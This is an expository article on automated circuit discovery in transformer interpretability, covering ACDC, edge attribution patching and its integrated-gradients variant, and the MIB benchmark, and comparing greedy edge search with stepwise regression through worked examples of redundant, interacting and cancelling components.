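# Greedy search in automated circuit discovery: its statistical failures and their remedies

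## Circuits, patching and stepwise regression

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. Given a network and a behaviour, such a method returns a circuit, a small set of the network's parts and connections that produces roughly the same behaviour when everything else is disrupted. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, through long series of experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates much of this work. ACDC removes connections one at a time and never restores one, which makes it a greedy search.

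Since 1960, statisticians have used greedy search, under the name of stepwise regression, to choose which variables to include in a model, and they have argued about its faults for decades. Circuit searches resemble stepwise regression closely enough that they may share those faults.

### The network as a graph

GPT-style language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

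The layers communicate through a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each head and each MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers. For example, the input to an MLP in layer 10 includes a separate term from every earlier head, including those in the first layer.

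Because of that sum, researchers can draw the network as a computational graph. Its nodes are the token input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final logits. A directed edge runs from node u to node v if the output of u is a term in the input of v. "Component" here means a node or an edge, whichever a search may keep or remove.

GPT-2 Small, the model that circuit researchers study most, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP. Adding the input and the logits gives 158 nodes, the count in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026). There are far more edges, partly because each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine where the head attends, and a value, which supplies the information it moves. If the layers are numbered from 0, a head in layer L has 1 + 13L nodes before it and three times as many incoming edges. Across the model, the heads have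 31,320 incoming edges, the MLPs 1,014 and the logits 157, for a total of 32,491, the same figure as in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The graph of Conmy and colleagues has 32,923 edges for the same model. The difference is exactly three edges per head, which is what drawing every query, key and value as a separate node would add. Other researchers draw finer graphs, with a node for each neuron or each token position.

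A circuit is a subgraph of this graph proposed to produce a given behaviour. Some definitions require the smallest subgraph that does so, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient and don't claim that it is the smallest. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, treat "circuit" as a working term whose meaning depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

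### The Greater-Than task

The running example is a behaviour of GPT-2 Small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model puts most of its probability on two-digit numbers above 17, such as "18" and "19". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced the task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using a slightly longer template ("from the year 1732 to the year 17"), 120 nouns for things that have a duration, and centuries from the twelfth to the eighteenth. They left out years that GPT-2 treats as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would then have no natural way to complete the century with two more digits.

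Their main measure is the probability difference. For a war that began in 1517 it is

PD = (sum of p(y) for y > 17) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ 17),

where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit ending y. It runs from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 prompts GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817, so the behaviour is strong enough to be worth explaining.

Each such prompt, called the clean prompt, needs a corrupted partner that has the same form but lacks the property under study. Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", so the example's partner is "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". In this prompt, the endings from 02 to 17 are also valid.

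### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation, the numbers it outputs on one input, with its activation on another input, to see how the model's output changes. To test a single attention head on the example, a researcher would

1. run the model on the clean prompt (1517) and record its output;
2. run it on the corrupted prompt (1501) and store all the activations;
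3. run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite that head's output with the stored one, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of the first run.

If probability shifts from endings above 17 towards lower ones, the head carried start-year information that the model used.

Overwriting a head's output changes the input of every later node, while patching an edge changes only what one node receives directly from the head. If the edge from the head to MLP 10 is patched, MLP 10's input includes the head's 1501 output, while MLP 11 still receives the 1517 output directly from the head. MLP 11 may still change, because it also receives MLP 10's output. An edge score is a number that estimates how much patching an edge changes the model's output.

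Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes this method, whereas ACDC inserts corrupted activations into a clean run. Restoring the behaviour shows that an activation was sufficient for it under those conditions, while breaking it shows that the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

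Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both example prompts concern a war and call for a two-digit number. A head that represents those shared facts has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little, even if the model depends on it heavily. Some researchers avoid the paired prompt and overwrite activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. Zeros in particular can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, and the output may then degrade sharply even if the overwritten component was unimportant.

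### Logit difference and KL divergence

Measuring how the output changes requires a metric, such as the probability difference or the logit difference. The logit difference is the logit of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, such as "18" minus "17" in this example. When a task has many right answers, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) adds up the logits of the right answers and those of the wrong answers separately before subtracting.

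Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because it matches the way a transformer adds up contributions from its components. A head that adds 2 to one logit makes the same contribution whatever the other heads do, but this may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where it started. The weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't increase.

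Both measures look only at the answers the researcher has chosen to compare. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q that of the patched model,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens y of P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

An invented example shows how KL divergence differs from a task score. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the full model gives a probability of 0.90 to endings above 17 and 0.10 to the rest. A patched model that gives 0.80 and 0.20 has a KL divergence of 0.037 (with natural logarithms). One that gives 0.97 and 0.03 does the task better than the full model, but its divergence is larger, at 0.053. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because a search that maximises a task score can end up with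 a subgraph that outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. The drawback is that KL divergence is also sensitive to changes unrelated to the task.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything outside it patched, reproduces the full model's behaviour. The test is activation patching on a large scale. Let i(e) be 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Then each node v receives

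sum over edges e = (u, v) of [ i(e) · z(u) + (1 − i(e)) · z′(u) ],

where z(u) is the output of node u in the present run and z′(u) its stored output from the corrupted prompt. With every i(e) equal to 1 this is the ordinary clean run, and with every i(e) equal to 0 it amounts to the corrupted run. In between, z(u) is usually not the ordinary clean activation, since u may itself have received some corrupted inputs.

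To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues in their 2024 paper rescale the result:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

Here m is the circuit's score on the task metric, b is the full model's score on clean prompts, and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. If the probability difference were 0.8 for the full model, −0.2 after corruption and 0.7 for the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.9. A circuit that overshoots the full model's score has a faithfulness above 1. Khadka uses KL divergence and defines faithfulness as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. This version cannot exceed 1. Neither version measures accuracy, since a faithful circuit for a model that gets dates wrong will get them wrong too.

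The hand-made Greater-Than circuit does well on this kind of test. Hanna and colleagues (2023) gave "01" inputs to everything outside the circuit and still measured a probability difference of 0.727, against 0.817 for the intact model. When they swapped the inputs, so that the circuit received the "01" data and the rest of the model received the normal data, the difference fell to −0.366. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit with 262 edges and found a KL divergence of 0.078 from the full model.

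The complete graph is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so a search has to trade faithfulness against size. It cannot test every subgraph, because each of the 32,491 edges can be either in or out, which gives 2 to the power 32,491 subgraphs, a number 9,781 digits long.

### Choosing variables in a regression

Statisticians met the same arithmetic in a simpler setting. Linear regression predicts a quantity y from p candidate predictors:

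y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + error.

Least squares chooses the coefficients β that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared differences between the observed and predicted values of y. An analyst with many candidate predictors usually wants to keep only a few, because a short model is easier to read and less likely to fit noise. Leaving a predictor out means fixing its coefficient at zero.

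A regression with p candidate predictors, each either in or out, has 2^p possible models, which is 1,024 for ten predictors. At a million models a second, fitting them all would take 18 minutes for 30 predictors, about 36 years for 50, and about 40 million billion years for 100. Modern optimisation methods can find the best subset in many larger problems without fitting every model, but for most of the subject's history analysts with more than a few dozen candidates had to search step by step.

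Forward selection starts with no predictors. It fits every one-predictor model, keeps the predictor that lowers the RSS most, then tries each remaining predictor alongside the first, and so on. Since an extra predictor never raises the RSS, the procedure needs a stopping rule, traditionally an F-test:

F = (RSS_old − RSS_new) / (RSS_new / (n − k − 1)),

where n is the number of observations and k the number of predictors in the larger model. When no candidate's F exceeds a preset threshold, the search ends. For 100 predictors this takes at most 5,050 fits.

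Backward elimination starts with all p predictors. It removes the one whose removal raises the RSS least, refits, and repeats until any further removal would raise the RSS too much. Unlike forward selection, it evaluates each predictor with all the other remaining predictors in the model, but it needs more observations than predictors to fit the first model.

Many people reserve the name "stepwise regression" for the mixed procedure, which goes back to an algorithm that M. A. Efroymson published in 1960. It adds predictors as forward selection does, but after each addition it checks whether an earlier predictor is no longer needed and removes it if so. Suppose x₁ enters first because it roughly tracks the sum of x₂ and x₃, and those two enter later. Efroymson's procedure can then drop x₁, which forward selection has to keep, but it still considers only one addition or removal at a time.

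A model built by greedy selection can still predict well. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) reports simulations in which forward selection and best subset selection were similarly accurate on new data throughout, by various measures. But circuit researchers want to know which parts of a network produce a behavior, and two models can predict equally well using different variables.

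Stepwise regression is only an analogy for circuit discovery. Edges correspond to predictors, patching an edge to setting a coefficient to zero, KL divergence to the RSS, and the prompts to the sample. ACDC starts with the whole graph and deletes edges, so it resembles backward elimination. Circuit researchers have the advantage that they can run the network as often as their budget allows and can usually generate more prompts, while statisticians often have only the data at hand. But their problem is harder in another respect, because effects in a linear regression add up, while those in a transformer pass through nonlinear layers, where the effect of one edge can depend heavily on which others remain.

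Statisticians have four classical complaints about stepwise selection. It can stop at a local optimum, where no single addition or removal improves the subset even though a quite different subset fits better. It is unstable, because a slightly different sample can change an early choice and with it all the later ones. It suffers from selection bias, because a predictor is most likely to be selected when chance has inflated its apparent effect, so the effects of the selected predictors look larger than they are. Finally, the p-values of the resulting model are invalid, because the usual formulas assume that the analyst chose the predictors before seeing the data.

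## How greedy searches choose a circuit

Whether these complaints apply to circuit discovery depends on how a search picks its edges. ACDC decides whether to keep each edge, one at a time, while most later methods score every edge first and then build a circuit from the high-scoring ones.

### ACDC line by line

ACDC takes a computational graph G, a set of clean prompts with their corrupted partners, and a threshold τ, a positive number that the researcher chooses. The pseudocode that Conmy and colleagues published amounts to these steps:

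1. Make a working graph H, which at first contains every edge of G.
2. Put the nodes in reverse topological order, so that every node comes after all the nodes that receive its output. The logits come first and the token input last.
3. Take the next node v and go through its incoming edges one at a time.
4. Remove the edge from H on trial, so that v receives the sending node's corrupted output instead of its present one. All earlier removals stay in force.
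5. Run H on all the prompts and compute KL(G‖H), the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If the trial removal has raised it by less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. When no nodes remain, return H as the circuit.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the working graph's divergence is 0.050. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.057, the search leaves the edge out and 0.057 becomes the new baseline. If removing it raises the divergence to 0.062, the search keeps the edge. The search always leaves out an edge whose removal lowers the divergence. Because the baseline moves, τ limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase. Twenty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.007 add 0.14 in total, although each one passes the test.

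Because ACDC works backward from the output, it can remove whole branches of the graph. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, it can no longer affect the logits. Removing any of its incoming edges then does not change the divergence, so ACDC removes them all at any positive threshold.

ACDC tests each edge once and never revisits the decision, even if later removals make a kept edge useless or a removed edge essential. Users can set the order in which it tests a node's incoming edges. Conmy and colleagues worked from later to earlier layers and from higher- to lower-numbered heads, and they report one task on which the order changed the results. ACDC can also fail on OR gates, where either of two components is enough on its own.

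Overshooting, which KL divergence rules out, can disrupt this kind of search. Conmy and colleagues saw this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In an early version of the search that maximised the logit difference, the working graph's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the hand-made circuit's was 3.55. When the working graph scores above the full model, removing a useful edge brings its score closer to the full model's. A rule based on matching that score may therefore remove or keep the same edge depending on when the search reaches it.

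On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. All 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. In 2023 this was good evidence that a program could do part of a circuit researcher's job, but it is a weak measure of accuracy. ACDC left out about three quarters of the 262 edges in the manually found circuit, and Conmy and colleagues caution that such circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

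### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it runs the network on all the prompts each time it tests removing an edge. It tests each edge once, which means nearly 33,000 tests for GPT-2 Small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates the problem when it says the computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The paper's alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

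For an edge from node u to node v, the EAP score is

score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥL.

Here z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt. L is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if v's input moved slightly in each direction, and the bracket is the change that patching would make to that input. Their product is a linear estimate of the change in loss. A forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and a single backward pass gives the gradients at every node. Researchers average the scores over many pairs of prompts.

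EAP's linear approximation can be inaccurate when the loss is curved. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and the correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27). The approximation is worst when the loss is flat at the clean prompt but steep further towards the corrupted one. Suppose the input is a single number z, and the loss is 1 − z when z is below 1 and 0 otherwise. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge that carries z a score of zero.

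Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. EAP-IG averages the gradient over m inputs spaced evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) · sum over k = 1, …, m of ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

Here x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which is about five times as slow as EAP. In the invented example, the five inputs are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, with gradients −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The gradients average −0.4, and multiplying by the difference of −2 gives a score of 0.8, close to the true change of 1.

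EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every EAP score would be zero too. EAP-IG uses gradients at the blended inputs, where they are generally not zero.

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered hand-made circuits, and it beat ACDC on two of three tasks. Hanna and colleagues showed that such overlap can mislead. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and small Greater-Than circuits were more faithful by about 0.1. EAP-IG's estimates of individual patching effects weren't consistently more accurate, but it was better at picking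 out the few dozen edges that matter most.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues did. Some of those edges may not be on any path through the circuit from the token input to the logits. Researchers then delete these edges, which can leave very little of the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search that builds the circuit backwards, starting with only the logits. At each step, the search considers every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, then adds the edge with the largest absolute score and that edge's sending node. It stops after n steps. Every edge in the result has a route to the logits, but some may have no route from the input, so a final clean-up is still necessary.

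A toy graph with two routes shows the difference. The edges of input → A → B → logits score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, and those of input → C → D → logits score 0.7, 1.2 and 0.1. With a limit of three edges, taking the highest scores selects C → D, A → B and input → C. None of these connects to the logits, so the clean-up deletes all three. The greedy construction adds B → logits, then A → B, then input → A, and returns a complete route with a total score of 1.8. It misses the other route, which totals 2.0, because D → logits scores only 0.1 and must be added before the edges behind it become available. Integer programming can find the best total directly, but it takes more computation.

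Hanna and colleagues found that building a circuit greedily gave more faithful results than taking the top-scoring edges, but greedy construction can't make up for inaccurate scores. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token input to the first MLP, which is necessary for that behaviour. The clean-up then removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

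### Pruning attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are much smaller than heads and MLPs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, classes these graphs with techniques that replace parts of the network with a model made of sparse features. A feature is an activation pattern that ideally represents one recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. Each graph covers a single prompt, and its edge weights measure how much each active feature contributes to the input of each later one. Attention patterns are held fixed so that these contributions can be summed.

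Even one prompt can produce far too many features to read, so researchers prune the graph by cumulative influence. They first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, which turns the weights into shares. A node's influence on the output is then the sum, over every path from that node to the output, of the product of the shares along the path. If A is the matrix of shares, the influences come from

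A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths of one length. Finally, they rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top until the running total reaches a chosen fraction of the whole. Edges go through the same procedure, each with an influence equal to its share times the influence of the node it enters.

For example, suppose the output receives 60% of its input from feature a and 40% from feature b. Feature a depends entirely on c, while b depends equally on c and d. The influences are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b, 0.8 for c (0.6 through a and 0.2 through b) and 0.2 for d, which add up to 2. With a cutoff of 80%, the rule keeps c, a and b, which together account for 90% of the total influence, and drops d.

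This procedure involves no patching, so its results are only as accurate as the weights. Because it takes absolute values, a feature can rank high even if its effects along two paths cancel out.

### How far the regression analogy goes

In statistics, the closest method to ACDC is backward elimination done in a single pass, without comparing all remaining predictors at every step. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe ACDC as removing the edges with the smallest measured effects, but the published algorithm doesn't rank edges. It tests them in a fixed order and removes each one whose measured effect is small enough, like an analyst who goes down a list of predictors once and drops each one that adds little to those still in the model. It may therefore remove an edge near the output even if hundreds of untested edges matter less. A single pass takes 32,923 trial removals on Conmy and colleagues'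 graph, while comparing all remaining edges at every step could take about 542 million.

Keeping the top-scoring edges resembles marginal screening, in which an analyst correlates each predictor with y separately and keeps the strongest. Neither method recomputes the scores after each choice, so both can discard edges or predictors that matter only in combination. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found a case of this on IOI in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. Certain heads in GPT-2 Small stop later heads from copying the wrong name. These heads are critical to the task, but their individual EAP scores are low, and a small EAP circuit omits some of them. To keep them, Gu and colleagues used EAP only as a lenient first screen. They then ran Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, which trains a mask over all of them jointly.

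Selecting edges by EAP score only loosely resembles marginal screening, which assesses each predictor with all the others absent. An EAP score estimates what happens when one edge changes and all the others stay intact, so the selection is more like ranking predictors by their t-statistics in the full regression and applying a single cutoff. Greedy construction resembles forward selection in adding one edge at a time, but forward selection refits the model after every addition. In greedy construction the scores never change, and earlier choices matter only because they determine which edges can connect.

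Removing an edge in ACDC also differs from removing a predictor from a regression, because ACDC doesn't retrain the network afterward. In a regression, least squares adjusts the remaining coefficients, and a correlated predictor can then account for much of what the removed one explained. After ACDC removes an edge, later nodes recompute their outputs from the changed input, but their weights stay the same.

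The biggest difference is where chance comes in. A regression analyst usually observes y with random error and can't set the predictors, so a predictor may seem to matter only because it's correlated with something else. A trained network, run without random sampling, gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. The researcher can also change one edge and leave everything upstream of it alone, so the measured effect is the true effect for that prompt, that corruption and that state of the other edges.

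The scores depend partly on chance, because researchers sample the prompts and their corrupted partners. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed each model's EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts from the same task, without changing the model. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, as did 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The scores could also change if 1517 were replaced with a year other than 1501, even if the clean prompts stayed the same.

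A p-value for an edge must refer to a population of prompts and corruptions. Sometimes that population is small enough to test in full. The Greater-Than template has 120 nouns, seven centuries and at most a hundred endings per century, so it allows no more than 84,000 clean prompts. A researcher could run them all with a fixed corruption, which would leave no sampling error for that template but would not establish how GPT-2 Small compares years in other sentences.

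### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used it. The circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA) and school science questions. It includes a model-task pair only if the full model is at least 75% accurate on that task. For each pair, entrants submit either nine circuits, with between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, or scores from which the organisers can build them. The organisers then use the logit difference to measure faithfulness on prompts that the entrants haven't seen.

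If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, MIB's two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

both taken from k = 0 to k = 1 and approximated from the sizes tested. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half. Their CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly at every size, but their CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. Since the measures have different aims, MIB's own baselines rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

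Three teams entered the circuit track in 2025. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their hybrid ensemble, which averages the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, was strongest on CPR. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but improved the selection. They discarded edges whose sign was unstable, guaranteed a minimum share of positive edges, and replaced greedy construction with integer programming. Their entry did especially well on CMD. These are the results for the three pairs of model and task that both teams attempted:

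| Method | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen MCQA | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Improved selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The improvements in CMD over EAP-IG are mostly about 0.01, and improved selection did much worse than EAP-IG for Llama-3.1 on MCQA (0.45 against 0.14). The hybrid ensemble has a clearer lead on CPR, but a score of 2.43 means that the logit difference of its circuits, measured from the corrupted baseline, was on average more than twice the full model's.

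Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that because CPR is an average over circuit sizes, very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. Large circuits also dominate the average, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, while the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to interpret, hardly count. A random ranking of the edges scores about 0.25 from that upper half alone. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, since including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

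*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported tests of RelP, which modifies the backward pass to get better estimates than the ordinary gradient. Compared with MIB's original results for Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution was first on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for each component by training. At each step it draws a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components while partly corrupting the rest, and adjusts all the scores together to preserve the behaviour. This produces a single ranking meant to work at every size, without a sequence of irreversible choices. However, Arora and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference, and CPR also rewards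 a large logit difference. Circuits that matched the full model exactly would score 1, so an average of 5.6 shows that the method is very good at finding components that push towards the right answer, but is only weak evidence of how closely its circuits reproduce the model.

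## Redundant and cancelling components, and the order of removal

ACDC tests an edge by removing it while the edges it has kept or not yet tested stay in place. This test is reliable only if the edge's effect doesn't depend much on which other edges are present. Transformers often combine signals in ways that break this condition, so a search that tests edges one at a time can go wrong.

### Components that can replace each other

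Sometimes either of two components is enough on its own. A simple model of this is the OR gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the components' outputs and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With x = y = 1, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Setting x to 0 gives 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1, so the search removes x. Setting y to 0 as well gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so the search keeps y. If it had tested y first, it would have removed y and kept x. Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, but each omits a component with the same role as the one it keeps.

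Conmy and colleagues built this gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1, and replaced removed activations with zeros. ACDC kept one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over all the components, also kept one, along with several nodes that are not part of the gate. A third method, which ranks heads by gradient, kept neither because both gradients are zero. At x = y = 1 the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so a slight change to either input leaves it below zero and doesn't change the output.

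EAP relies on the same gradient and fails in the same way. A lenient first cut, like the one Gu and colleagues used to keep low-scoring heads, wouldn't help, because an edge with a score of exactly zero ranks alongside the thousands of edges that do nothing. EAP-IG should do better. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until both reach 0.5, then stays constant. At the five points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each input gets a score of 0.4 in absolute value. This is only arithmetic on a toy gate, but it shows why moving both inputs at once can detect an effect that is missed when only one moves.

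*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a similar case in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, and so is one with only B. Both have one node, so choosing the smallest faithful circuit doesn't decide between them. A stricter test fixes one node's value in both the full model and the circuit, and requires the two outputs to agree. With an input of 1 and A fixed at 0, the full model still outputs 1 through B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test of this kind.

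Conmy and colleagues also found order dependence in a trained network, a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The task was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, the model should predict "ley". The search gave better circuits when it tested the heads within each layer from the lowest number to the highest, the reverse of the usual order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so the difference comes from the search rather than the network. The paper doesn't give the size of the improvement.

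### Components that only work together

ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either is missing. Removing either input from the full graph changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps both. A forward selection that started with an empty circuit would stop without adding either input, because adding x or y alone leaves the output at 0.

A similar problem arises in regression. Suppose y is a signal, x₂ is unrelated noise with the same variance, and x₁ = y + 10x₂. Together, x₁ and x₂ predict y exactly, since y = x₁ − 10x₂. But x₁ alone explains only 1% of the variance of y, and x₂ alone explains none. With 100 observations, neither would usually reach the customary F threshold of about 4, so forward selection would tend to stop with an empty model, while backward elimination would keep both. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it is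 unrelated to y but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor.

The direction of patching determines which gates a method can recover. ACDC patches from a corrupted run into a clean one, which is called noising; the reverse is called denoising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed OR gates, AND gates and additive gates (those in which each input contributes a separate amount). Noising one input at a time reveals every input to AND and additive gates, while denoising reveals every input to OR and additive gates.

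Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, reduce the difference to one quantity. Let f(x, y) be the output when each input is either clean (1) or corrupted (0). The noising effect of x is f(1,1) − f(0,1), its denoising effect is f(1,0) − f(0,0), and the first minus the second is the interaction:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction is −1 for the OR gate, 1 for the AND gate and 0 for a sum. In a real network, y stands for everything that bypasses the component under test.

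Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, but only 0.51 on Greater-Than. It fell to 0.10 on Greater-Than in the larger GPT-2 XL. The correlation also depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it changed them more drastically. Interactions are thus too large to ignore on the running example, where patching in one direction gives a ranking that agrees only partly with the ranking from the other.

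Some benchmarks would not reveal the problem. Researchers often test circuit methods on small transformers compiled from programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models and found no measurable interaction in 99 of them.

### Components that cancel

Backward elimination can also keep components that it could safely drop. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 2, to which component x contributes +1 and component y −1. Removing x lowers the difference to 1, and the KL divergence from the full model is 0.067. Removing y raises the difference to 3, and the divergence is 0.041. Removing both leaves the logit difference at 2, and the divergence is zero.

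At a threshold of 0.01, ACDC keeps both components, because removing either one alone raises the divergence by more than the threshold. At 0.05, the result depends on the order. If the search tests y first, it removes y and then x, since removing x brings the divergence back to zero. If it tests x first, it keeps x and then removes y. The final circuit then has a divergence of 0.041, and the search never returns to x, even though removing it would now bring the divergence to zero. In this example, forward selection from an empty circuit correctly leaves out both components, since adding either one alone makes the fit worse.

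Whether a circuit should include such a pair depends on the circuit's purpose. A smaller circuit without them predicts the same output on these prompts, but both components are active in the real network, so an account of how the network works would have to mention them.

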